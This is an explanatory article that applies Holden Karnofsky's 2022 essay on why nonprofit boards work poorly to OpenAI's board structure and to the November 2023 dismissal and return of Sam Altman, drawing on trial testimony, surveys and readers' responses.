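# Karnofsky's "Nonprofit Boards are Weird" and the governance of AI labs

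## Nonprofit boards, Karnofsky and OpenAI before November 2023

"Nonprofit Boards are Weird" is an essay that the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in June 2022. Karnofsky argues that a nonprofit's board, the small group of people who formally control it, has complete power but knows little about the organisation, has unclear duties and answers to nobody. The essay does not discuss artificial intelligence. It is relevant to the governance of AI companies because Karnofsky had earlier spent about four years on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and because in November 2023 that board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost control of the company within days.

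### What a nonprofit board is

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board of directors formally controls it. Karnofsky's *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* describes how such a board usually works. It has between 3 and 10 directors, sometimes many more, and most of them have jobs elsewhere. They meet every few months. Employees, above all the chief executive, set much of the agenda, report on recent work and ask the directors to approve items such as the budget. A majority of the directors can do anything, including dismissing the chief executive, dissolving the organisation, and adding or removing directors. They ordinarily make very little use of these powers. Most votes are formalities, the chief executive leads the decision-making, and an employee may never have spoken to a director.

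A company's board has similar powers, but it answers to shareholders. In the standard corporation, as Karnofsky describes it in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, shareholders elect the directors with one vote per share, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Shareholders who dislike the results can replace the directors, and they have a reason to pay attention because they gain or lose money with the company. A nonprofit has roughly the same structure without the shareholders. Its directors choose new directors themselves, and only a majority of the board can remove one.

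Karnofsky compares most systems of government to a funnel. The wide end is the people the institution is meant to serve, such as voters or shareholders, who take little part in daily decisions. The narrow end is a chief executive, who takes part in all of them and answers to someone else. In a nonprofit the funnel is very short, because it is unclear who belongs at the wide end. Karnofsky had no better design, and thought the nonprofit form was probably the best of the common structures for its purpose.

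### The post's date, origin and basis

Chartable, a podcast directory, dates the audio version of the boards essay to 23 June 2022 and the audio version of "Ideal governance" to 5 April 2022. The earlier post is about what system of governance a company, nonprofit or country should adopt if it could start from scratch. Karnofsky's most practical reason for raising the question was that he had spoken with the heads of more than three organisations that found no ordinary structure satisfactory. His example was a company developing AI. The stakes of these organisations' work seemed too high for shareholders to control it, yet the organisations were too young and small to be run like governments.

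He then considered the options open to such a company and liked none of them. Ordinary shareholder control would give the decisions to investors. Control by a nonprofit board would make it hard to raise money and was also "just a weird system of governance". Letting founders keep a permanent majority of the votes would amount to a dictatorship, and a system of worldwide representation would suit a small company poorly in its early days. A footnote first explained the word "weird", and Karnofsky added that he might write more. The June essay is that longer explanation. AI companies were therefore among his reasons for taking up the general topic in April, but the June essay does not mention them.

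Karnofsky bases the essay on his own experience. When he wrote it, he sat on the board of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation he helped to found, and on four other boards, and he had sat on others before. He estimated that more than half of his opinions came from boards he had dealt with as a funder but did not sit on. He had no experience of company boards and guessed that about half of his points would apply to them. He had also skimmed about ten books on boards before settling on one he thought good, Ram Charan's *Boards that Lead*, which is about companies.

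Karnofsky generalises in the essay from his own experience, without data or cases that an outsider could check. He wrote that he could not give real-life examples, and called the essay a "quick, informal shot" at a subject that he wished someone would study properly. His sample probably leans towards the kinds of organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, which are not typical of hospitals, universities or local charities. But few people deal with as many boards as a large funder does, and fewer still see them both as a director and from outside.

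The essay opens with a notice that anything resembling a veiled remark about one reader's organisation is really about at least three. Karnofsky reports that several people from different organisations read a draft and each suspected that he meant theirs. The only nonprofits he names are GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, as an example of one organisation splitting off from another. He does not mention OpenAI. His years on its board are included in the "bunch of other boards" on which he had served in the past, but nothing in the text shows how much they shaped his views, if at all. The essay also quotes at length from a published interview with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, who was then still a director of OpenAI. Hoffman is discussing how boards in general should treat a chief executive, so the quotation is no sign that Karnofsky was covertly writing about OpenAI.

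### Karnofsky's career and his ties to two AI companies

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors. He then co-founded Open Philanthropy with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is among the largest funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. One of its concerns is the danger that advanced AI might pose to humanity, and this concern led Karnofsky to OpenAI.

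In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support, but Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week. This plan called for much more involvement than the few hours a year that he later described as normal for a director.

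The grant announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple married in August 2017, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, and Daniela Amodei also worked at OpenAI for a time. For part of his time on the board, Karnofsky therefore oversaw an organisation that employed members of his household.

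When Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, OpenAI named Karnofsky as one of the four remaining directors, and it listed him again in March 2019. His departure is harder to date because OpenAI did not announce it. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed the sequence from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky's name disappeared from OpenAI's list of directors between October and November 2021, and the tax filing for that year still includes him among those who had served during it. He gave a potential conflict of interest as his reason for leaving. The Amodei siblings had left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic, a competitor, partly because they thought OpenAI under Altman was becoming too commercial and giving too little weight to safety. Karnofsky remained a director of OpenAI for most of a year after they left.

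Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, joined the board on 8 September 2021. Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* describes her as his successor. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her for a seat that belonged permanently to Open Philanthropy. The grant announcement does not give Open Philanthropy a permanent seat, and OpenAI's bylaws left the choice of new directors to a majority of the board. Karnofsky could therefore have recommended a successor but not appointed one alone.

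Karnofsky moved closer to AI work in 2023, when he took leave as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and then became its director of AI strategy. In 2024 he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that he joined Anthropic in January 2025, which the company confirmed. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of protocols for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models.

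Karnofsky's financial interests come through his wife, who is Anthropic's president. In comments on an online forum, he disclosed that she held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he still owed OpenAI confidentiality about what he had learned as a director. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, the 80,000 Hours interviewer put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate" and said people should not simply trust him. He also said the conflict of interest had made it easier to join Anthropic, since nobody would have regarded him as neutral at a nonprofit.

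Some of these ties already existed when he wrote the essay in June 2022. His wife was helping to run Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, whose board he had left the year before. The essay makes no claim about either company, so the conflict of interest does little to weaken its general argument. The conflict matters more when someone, especially Karnofsky, uses the argument to judge OpenAI or to praise a different design at Anthropic.

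### How OpenAI's board controlled a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Musk and Altman as its first two directors. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected to raise without offering investors a return. They therefore placed a new company, OpenAI LP, under the existing nonprofit, and announced it on 11 March 2019 (OpenAI 2019).

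Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but their returns were capped. The first round of investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a campaign document about OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes a reason Altman gave for the cap in 2020. If OpenAI succeeded, he said, it might capture an immense share of all future value, and "that is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

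The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors received no control. The company's primary fiduciary duty (its legal duty to act in the interest of something other than itself) was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's published statement of its mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and the paperwork opened with a warning about this in a large purple box. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

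OpenAI's legal structure gained layers as it raised money. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, shortly before the restructuring of October 2025 the board governed the nonprofit, which wholly owned a management company, which in turn controlled the for-profit business. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in that business, having invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. It had no seat on the nonprofit board, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes, and so no formal say in how the directors used their power.

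*Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, describes the directors' task as representing the interests of "humanity" rather than those of OpenAI's financial backers. The directors answered only to themselves and had the authority to decide whether and when the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the work that people do.

OpenAI had thus kept the kind of board that Karnofsky describes and put a fast-growing business underneath it. Investors had a financial stake, as shareholders do in an ordinary company, but they could not vote the directors out. The directors had full formal power, meaning what a board may do under its bylaws. The purple box could not give them practical power, meaning what a board can carry through against the wishes of staff, investors and partners. That power was likely to shrink as the company came to depend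 on Microsoft's money and on employees who held equity.

The board's membership changed often, and public records of it conflict. OpenAI listed eight directors in its March 2019 announcement, including Shivon Zilis, a former adviser. Its new website, published the same day, named Sue Yoon instead of Zilis, as did the tax filing for that year. After Karnofsky left, the board had nine members. Hoffman resigned in January 2023, Zilis in March and Will Hurd, a former congressman, in July. The board did not replace them.

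That left six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The three outside directors were Toner, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. A majority of six is four, so the outside directors could dismiss Altman only if Brockman or Sutskever voted with them.

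## Why Karnofsky called nonprofit boards weird

Karnofsky starts from a rule about how any organisation should divide its work and argues that nonprofit boards break most of it. He also claims that hardly anyone has worked out what a director's job is.

### The ownership model

The rule is that one person should "own" each task an organisation wants done well. The owner has the power to make the decisions the task requires, and enough engagement (time and attention) to make them well. The owner also has responsibility, meaning everyone agrees that they get the credit if the task goes well and the blame if it goes badly. Accountability means that the owner faces some consequence for a bad result. Responsibility can exist without accountability. For example, everyone may blame a founder for a failed programme, but the founder may still keep the job and get money for another one.

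Karnofsky expects trouble whenever the people in charge lack responsibility, power, attention or accountability. If nobody is responsible, nothing gets done. Someone responsible but without power can't do much, and someone with both may still do a dreadful job if they pay little attention or have nothing to lose. In his view, an ordinary company mostly avoids these problems because the chief executive makes the decisions, works on little else and takes the blame for poor results. Each manager below is in the same position for a smaller part of the work.

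One reader of the essay recommended the work of Robert Greenleaf, an American writer on management who did not accept this model. Greenleaf thought that concentrating authority in a single chief executive harmed both the organisation and the chief executive. He wanted the leader to be first among equals, with a board far more engaged than boards usually are.

The model also suits oversight less well than running a programme. A director who knew as much as the chief executive and spent as many hours on the organisation would be a second chief executive, so overseers under any structure have to work with less knowledge than the person they oversee. A more reasonable requirement is that somebody own the narrower task of judging the chief executive, with enough time to do it and some consequence for doing it badly.

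### How a nonprofit board departs from the model

A nonprofit board has all the power that the model requires but falls short on its other requirements. Engagement is low because most directors give the board only a few hours a year. Employees could tell them more, but Karnofsky often sees employees who find the directors mysterious or frightening and share little with them. As a result, he says, boards commonly either micromanage whatever topics the chief executive happens to raise, which mostly wastes the staff's time, or approve anything. On the rare occasion when a board should step in, it is unclear how the directors would learn of the problem.

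Karnofsky writes that directors often know "almost nothing" about the organisation they control. The nearest survey figure is milder. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business survey of 924 nonprofit directors in the fall of 2014, 27 percent said they did not believe their fellow directors had a strong understanding of the organisation's mission and strategy. A director can lack a strong understanding and still know a good deal. But the figure may understate the problem, because directors were judging other directors. Employees, the group Karnofsky was comparing them with, might have judged them more harshly.

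Everyone agrees that the board is responsible for the organisation, but often nobody has settled which director is responsible for what. Karnofsky has seen strong "bystander effects" at crucial moments, with each person waiting for another to act. Directors may also disagree about what they are jointly meant to achieve. His example is a charity whose mission is to help animals everywhere. One director may take this to mean helping as many animals as possible, which could point towards farm animals, and another may take it to mean helping animals in the way the charity always has. They could then reach opposite verdicts on the chief executive from the same year's work.

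Accountability is weakest of all, because only fellow directors can remove a director who neglects the job, and they may be neglecting it too. Karnofsky adds that many nonprofits choose directors carelessly and end up with a mix of famous people and large donors. Boards still rely on personal and professional networks to find new members, according to *Available Briefs* from BoardSource, an American organisation that studies and advises nonprofit boards. Recruiting through friends is understandable when few people want the work, but a director may hesitate to vote against the friend who brought them in.

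These faults matter because, in Karnofsky's view, only the board can reliably hold the chief executive accountable. If the directors do not notice that the mission is failing, probably nobody else with the power to act will.

### Why company boards suffer less

Karnofsky guessed that company boards are about half as weird as nonprofit boards. Company directors also have other jobs and vague individual responsibilities, but they know their shared goal is to maximise the company's financial value, and shareholders can replace them.

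| | Chief executive | Company board | Nonprofit board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Runs the organisation | Can dismiss the chief executive | Can dismiss the chief executive |
| Engagement | High | Low | Low, often a few hours a year |
| Responsibility | Clear | Clear for the whole board, unclear for each director | Unclear for both |
| Accountability | The board can dismiss them | Shareholders can replace them | Only fellow directors can remove them |

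Shareholders also hold ultimate power and pay little attention, but Karnofsky distinguishes them from nonprofit directors in a footnote. Shareholders' own money is at stake, which is a kind of accountability, and they make up for their low engagement by choosing representatives whom they can hold to account. Nonprofit directors are themselves the representatives, with nobody above them to hold them to account, and many have little personal stake in how the organisation does.

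The financial goal also gives a company's directors information that a nonprofit's directors lack. When a company's chief executive does badly, the accounts usually show it eventually and shareholders complain. A nonprofit's accounts show whether the chief executive can raise money, which is only part of the job. If a tutoring charity raised more every year while its pupils learned nothing, its budget, staff numbers and donor list would all look healthy. Customers would stop paying a tutoring company that taught them nothing, but the charity's donors are not its pupils and may never find out. The directors would have to look for evidence of learning, and they have only a few hours a year to do it.

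Shareholders are a looser check than this comparison suggests. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covered about 600 directors of American public companies. Roughly half thought that at least one of their colleagues should be replaced. Shareholders had left these colleagues in place despite having the power to remove them. Of the directors who wanted a colleague replaced, 39 percent gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

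A reader of the essay offered two company examples that support the same point. When Steve Jobs returned to Apple, he got rid of many of the directors who were supposed to oversee him. At Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, founder and chief executive Elizabeth Holmes controlled most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders could not replace the board. The advantage Karnofsky sees in company boards depends on shareholders who are independent of the chief executive and willing to act.

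### What a director's job is

A board with engaged and accountable directors can still fail if they do not know what they are supposed to do. Karnofsky looked for convincing answers to some basic questions about the role and found no standard reference. When the chief executive asks for approval, should a director defer, ask a few questions as a check, or refuse until personally convinced? How much should a director learn about the organisation, and how? What should prompt a board to consider a new chief executive or a new director? When he put such questions to people who might join a board, they typically said they did not know and asked what he thought. Employees were just as unsure, even about whether they could raise a concern with the board.

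Guidance for boards exists, such as Independent Sector's *Principles for Good Governance*, which is meant for any organisation. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that most of his points appear somewhere in the literature. But he complains that he could not find a good, concise and reasonably complete treatment, and that few directors had thought the matter through.

American law defines part of a director's job. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and to act as a reasonably prudent person would in the same position. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests before their own, for example by disclosing a conflict of interest and staying out of the vote. "Zero accountability" is thus an overstatement. A director who steals from a charity or ignores its affairs altogether can face legal action, and one reader advised prospective directors to check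 that the organisation carries insurance against such claims. But courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed decision, and neither duty covers how to recognise an ineffective chief executive. A director can read the papers, ask sensible questions, declare every conflict and still keep an ineffective chief executive for ten years.

John Carver, an American governance theorist, went much further with a model called Policy Governance, which Karnofsky does not discuss. The board decides the organisation's "ends", meaning what it should accomplish, for whom and at what cost. Everything else is "means", which the board leaves to the chief executive within written limits. The board then judges the chief executive against both the ends and the limits. This settles when directors should defer to the chief executive, and it forces them to agree on what the mission requires.

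Adopting Policy Governance does not ensure that directors give it the attention it needs. A founder and chief executive whose nonprofit had adopted it, imperfectly by the founder's own account, wrote in response to the essay that directors' combination of great power and low engagement was still the hardest part. Even a healthy organisation faces an extremely important decision every three to five years, and the directors usually lack the information to make it well, so they delay while they catch up, or they guess. The founder spent a significant part of each working year keeping directors engaged enough to avoid this. Under this arrangement, chief executives are in charge of informing the directors who judge them. Carver's model also does not settle who will act if directors neglect their duties under it.

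Survey evidence supports a moderate version of Karnofsky's second claim. BoardSource has studied nonprofit boards since 1994 through its Leading with Intent series. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) summarises the 2024 findings, which were that boards spend too little time understanding their roles, although they consider this very important, and too little learning about the organisation's programmes. Boards that understood their role better spent more time on strategy. However, boards rated themselves strongest in oversight and in looking after the mission, the work Karnofsky thinks they are badly placed to do. These self-ratings are weak evidence against him, because a board that never looks closely at its chief executive has little reason to doubt its own oversight.

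The people who answer these surveys may not be typical either. BoardSource warns in *Survey collection* (2026) that the latest round, a non-random sample of chief executives and board chairs who chose to take part, may not represent American charities in general. People who volunteer for a governance survey and receive a governance toolkit for completing it probably care more about governance than their peers.

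Karnofsky's statements about reviews are his easiest to check. He writes that many nonprofits have no formal, regular review of the chief executive, and that he is not sure he has ever seen a board with a regular process for reviewing each director. He gives no count, and neither do the headline findings from 2024. The New York Stock Exchange requires the boards of listed companies to evaluate themselves every year, but American charities face no such general rule. Company directors in PwC's survey still saw room to improve how their boards assess themselves.

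More recently, Rae (2026) made a similar complaint in *Nonprofit Boards Are Failing the Sector. Here's How to Fix Them*, calling boards a weak link where they lack an interest in governance or the skills to meet their legal duties. This is also a practitioner's judgement without measurements, but Rae reached it without relying on the organisations Karnofsky knew.

### Objections from readers in 2022

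One reader who had served on about ten boards over 16 years thought the essay described badly run boards, not boards in general, and guessed that 30 to 70 percent of boards govern poorly. Even the lower figure would make the faults common, so the disagreement is mainly about their cause. Some boards with the same legal form are run well, so the form does not make failure inevitable. But it does make a badly run board hard for anyone outside to fix.

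The same reader suggested three remedies. A board can turn a vague mission into plans and measurable goals, although organisations can ignore or misuse these. Employees and others who deal with the board can assess its work. Most importantly, the bylaws can allow outsiders to remove directors. The reader advised founders to include this rule from the start, because boards seldom want to give up power later. However, the reader had also seen boards give up power voluntarily and employees successfully demand limits on it.

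Karnofsky replied that he broadly agreed with these recommendations. He thought they were partial remedies that often bring problems of their own but are often still worth adopting. He had seen few nonprofit boards that answered to anyone else, and he had no solid examples of how such accountability works. His premise that only the board can remove a director therefore describes the usual arrangement, and founders can choose a different one.

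Some organisations already elect their boards. A reader pointed to national effective altruism associations in France, Norway and Germany, whose members elect the board every one or two years. Another reader had served on the eight-seat board of a student housing cooperative. Outside institutions filled two seats, the full membership elected two, and each of the cooperative's four houses elected one. Residents of a cooperative are easy to identify and soon notice problems such as broken heating. Karnofsky thought elections could suit membership organisations but asked who would get a vote elsewhere. Animals cannot vote for the board of an animal charity, and people who have not yet received a charity's help may not know that it exists.

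Elections also don't solve the problem of engagement. The reader who proposed them admitted that the average member often knows too little to judge a director, and that voters may prefer charm to competence. Members of an association are then much like small shareholders, except that they have no money at stake.

One reader disputed the claim that only the board can reliably hold a chief executive to account, noting that large funders have enormous power over small organisations and often investigate them thoroughly. Karnofsky ran such a funder and knew this well. A funder can force a change by threatening to stop paying, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive, and it may care only about the project it pays for.

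A retired management consultant described how funders' demands can obstruct oversight. The new head of a government agency with more than a dozen grants asked the roughly 20 administrators who reported to the funders for summaries of what they reported. Many refused, and when the agency head insisted, they complained to city council members, who took their side. The agency head struggled to get an overview of the agency, even though each funder could follow its own grant. Any nonprofit with several restricted grants could face the same conflict.

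The argument also applies less to small organisations. Some nonprofits are one person's project and would probably close without that person, so a board that threatens to replace the chief executive is in effect threatening to close the organisation. Karnofsky thought that a year-old nonprofit with three employees should not spend much energy on building a great board. A negligent board can do more harm when the organisation controls more.

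By "weird," Karnofsky means that boards create many sources of friction that most relationships between a supervisor and the person supervised lack. Calling boards weird doesn't commit him to the view that another structure would work better, and he allows that there may be no way to remove these sources of friction.

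## What Karnofsky asked of directors, tested on the firing of Sam Altman

Karnofsky found no good description of a director's job, so he wrote his own. It centres on a few core duties on which a board must not defer to the chief executive. The most important is judging how well the chief executive is doing. Directors must also protect the board's powers, watch for risks that could do the organisation irreversible harm, and decide for themselves who joins and leaves the board. They should stay out of the way on everything else.

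### The core duties

A chief executive can weaken a board without meaning any harm. Karnofsky's examples are signing a contract that requires an outsider's permission for some future decision, moving activities to an affiliate the board does not control, and changing the bylaws. The chief executive's interests may differ from the board's in these cases, so directors need to reach their own view. Irreversible risks matter because replacing the chief executive does little good if the organization has already been destroyed. The choice of directors matters because a chief executive who controls it picks the people who will evaluate the chief executive's work.

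Karnofsky borrows part of his scheme from Reid Hoffman, who compares a board's attitude toward the chief executive to a traffic light. At green, the chief executive makes the decisions and directors only advise. At red, the directors know they need a new chief executive, although the present one may stay for a while and may not have been told. At yellow, they are unsure. They should then acknowledge this to each other and agree on what would settle the question and how long they can take, because open-ended doubt cripples the chief executive and the company. Karnofsky likes this scheme but thinks directors have work to do even at green, since a chief executive who is doing well can still propose a contract that limits what the board can do.

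Karnofsky suggests that the full board set aside about an hour a year to discuss large risks, and more time whenever a third of the directors think something is serious. A footnote gives rough thresholds.

| Matter | Serious enough for the board | Usually not |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A decision that raises the chance of collapse by at least 10 percentage points | Arguably wasteful spending |
| Financial controls | Faults an auditor has raised, or no audit, until there is a plan to fix them | Most other accounting matters |
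| Publicity | No good team or crisis plan at an organisation exposed to scandal | A decision that might attract one critical article |
| Assets | Moving about a third of what the nonprofit owns outside the board's control | A foreign affiliate set up to take donations |
| Staff | Doubling or halving the workforce | Smaller changes |

Karnofsky judges a director by whether they would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would serve the mission. A director must be willing to cause conflict, but also to go along with the chief executive for years when nothing is wrong. He thinks famous people often lack the time or willingness to fight, and he would limit the number of directors who work for the chief executive.

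Karnofsky's practical suggestions are ordinary ones that he had seen work and that many boards neglect. One director can act as staff liaison, talking to employees often and in confidence. Boards should routinely schedule closed sessions without the chief executive, because asking for one signals a complaint. For the chief executive's regular review, a director can interview their direct reports and write up the results, although staff often hold back even when promised anonymity. He recommends regular reviews of directors too. If an employee chairs the board, an outside director should take the lead in making sure the board does its job.

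One reader of the essay recommended a "consent agenda", which lets a board pass all its routine items in a single vote unless a director asks to discuss one. Another wanted directors to talk confidentially with randomly chosen employees, so that they would not get all their information through management.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo fired Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman and director, and he resigned from the company. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

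Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*). D'Angelo stayed, and former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and economist Larry Summers joined him. In the negotiations, the departing directors got Altman and Brockman to return without board seats and Altman to accept an investigation.

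The most detailed evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He filed it in 2024, and the trial began in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The witnesses testified under oath, but both sides chose their questions to win a case about OpenAI's charitable purpose, in which the wisdom of firing Altman was a side issue.

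### Judging the chief executive

Directors can judge a chief executive only if they know what is going on. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). In a 2024 podcast, she had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. McCauley said in a deposition that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

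Taylor and Summers rejected these criticisms in *The Economist* in May 2024. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That makes the failure to tell the board easier to understand, since few people at OpenAI expected the product to become so important. But it doesn't answer the complaint that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about safety processes.

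The board's limited contact with the company also made matters worse. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. This fits Karnofsky's description of directors who engage little. More visits would not necessarily have helped if the chief executive was misleading the directors, but a staff liaison might have.

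Senior staff did eventually approach the directors. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

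Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people he named as witnesses. In one passage, he accused Altman of misreporting a company lawyer's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through a safety review. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the review had taken place, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also did not know whether the directors had followed up on his suggestions of whom to interview.

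Murati has since supported the general complaint under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and was at times deceptive with her. Two senior executives with first-hand experience had therefore lost confidence in his honesty, which is a good reason for a board to consider replacing him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit board cannot accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

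The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. A board may lawfully make any decision within its discretion, so WilmerHale's finding does not settle whether the directors were right. Under Karnofsky's stricter test, that depends on whether a new chief executive would have served the mission better.

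The directors also seem to have gone from green to red without a yellow period that Altman knew about. Hoffman's scheme allows this, since a board may plan a replacement in secret. But it also allows the board to keep the chief executive in place while it looks for a successor and tests its evidence. OpenAI's directors gave up that time because they feared what Altman would do with it.

### The board's membership and the vote count

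The board was able to fire Altman because it had not filled its three empty seats. Loeber asked at the time whether the directors were deadlocked over new appointments, and press reports soon confirmed that they were. By contrast, D'Angelo joined within about two months of Musk's departure in February 2018.

OpenAI's board had nine directors in 2022, so dismissing Altman would have taken five votes. The four directors who dismissed him in November 2023 would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, who had all left the board by then.

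| Period | Directors | Votes needed | Would the same four have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | No |
| After Hoffman left, January 2023 | 8 | 5 | No |
| After Zilis left, March 2023 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| After Hurd left, July 2023 | 6 | 4 | Yes |

Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. Four votes would still have been a majority of seven, but a seventh director could have talked one of the four out of it or warned Altman.

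Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, a change he attributed to the rapid departures from the board. Altman may have brought this about himself. A reader who added to Loeber's timeline, citing a report by the news site Semafor, wrote that Altman forced Hoffman out.

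Altman was also trying to remove Toner that autumn. A paper she co-wrote in October 2023 compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. Altman also needed four votes, and with Brockman and Sutskever he would have had only three. *The New Yorker* reported in December 2023 that he approached directors individually, and that some of them compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

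In Karnofsky's terms, the board was right to resist a chief executive's attempt to choose his own overseers. But it had neglected the same duty for months by leaving seats empty. The majority that fired Altman could have used its four votes to appoint new directors first. That would have alerted Altman, and Sutskever might have changed his mind, but the decision would have depended less on one person.

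The directors' independence was also questionable. Half the board worked for OpenAI. Loeber objected that D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat service that partly competed with OpenAI, and that Toner and McCauley both advised the same AI governance organisation, so they would tend to vote together. No evidence has emerged that Poe influenced D'Angelo's vote. That directors shared beliefs about AI safety is a weaker objection, because Karnofsky wants directors who care enough about the mission to fight over it.

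### Guarding the board's powers

The board had less success with decisions that moved value or activity outside its control. In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had not told directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies under OpenAI's name. OpenAI called this a temporary arrangement to get the fund started quickly. The fund is the kind of affiliate that Karnofsky says directors should ask about.

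Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 was far larger. Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in this deal without adequately evaluating what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion by the time of his testimony, and asked whether the nonprofit lacked money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Whether the deal crossed Karnofsky's threshold of a third of the assets depends on what OpenAI's future profits were worth in 2023, which neither figure establishes. The deal also made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, which could offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff.

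### Formal power and practical power

Altman himself had described the board's power to dismiss him as a safeguard, saying in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the crisis, the philosopher Toby Ord said, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

Karnofsky is concerned with whether directors will use their formal power well, and his essay does not prepare them for staff, investors and partners who refuse to accept the result. A reader of the essay came closer to this problem, arguing that directors have little real power in normal times and that a mid-level employee often has more influence over the organisation's direction.

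The employees' threat worked because Microsoft made it credible. They could leave together for a company that already had the computing power they needed. Staff at a typical charity could not all find equivalent jobs in a weekend, so their directors could probably wait out a protest. Microsoft had no formal say at OpenAI, which an expert quoted by Fortune (2023) found unusual for a business that needed so much capital. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the crisis that he would push for changes to the board's structure.

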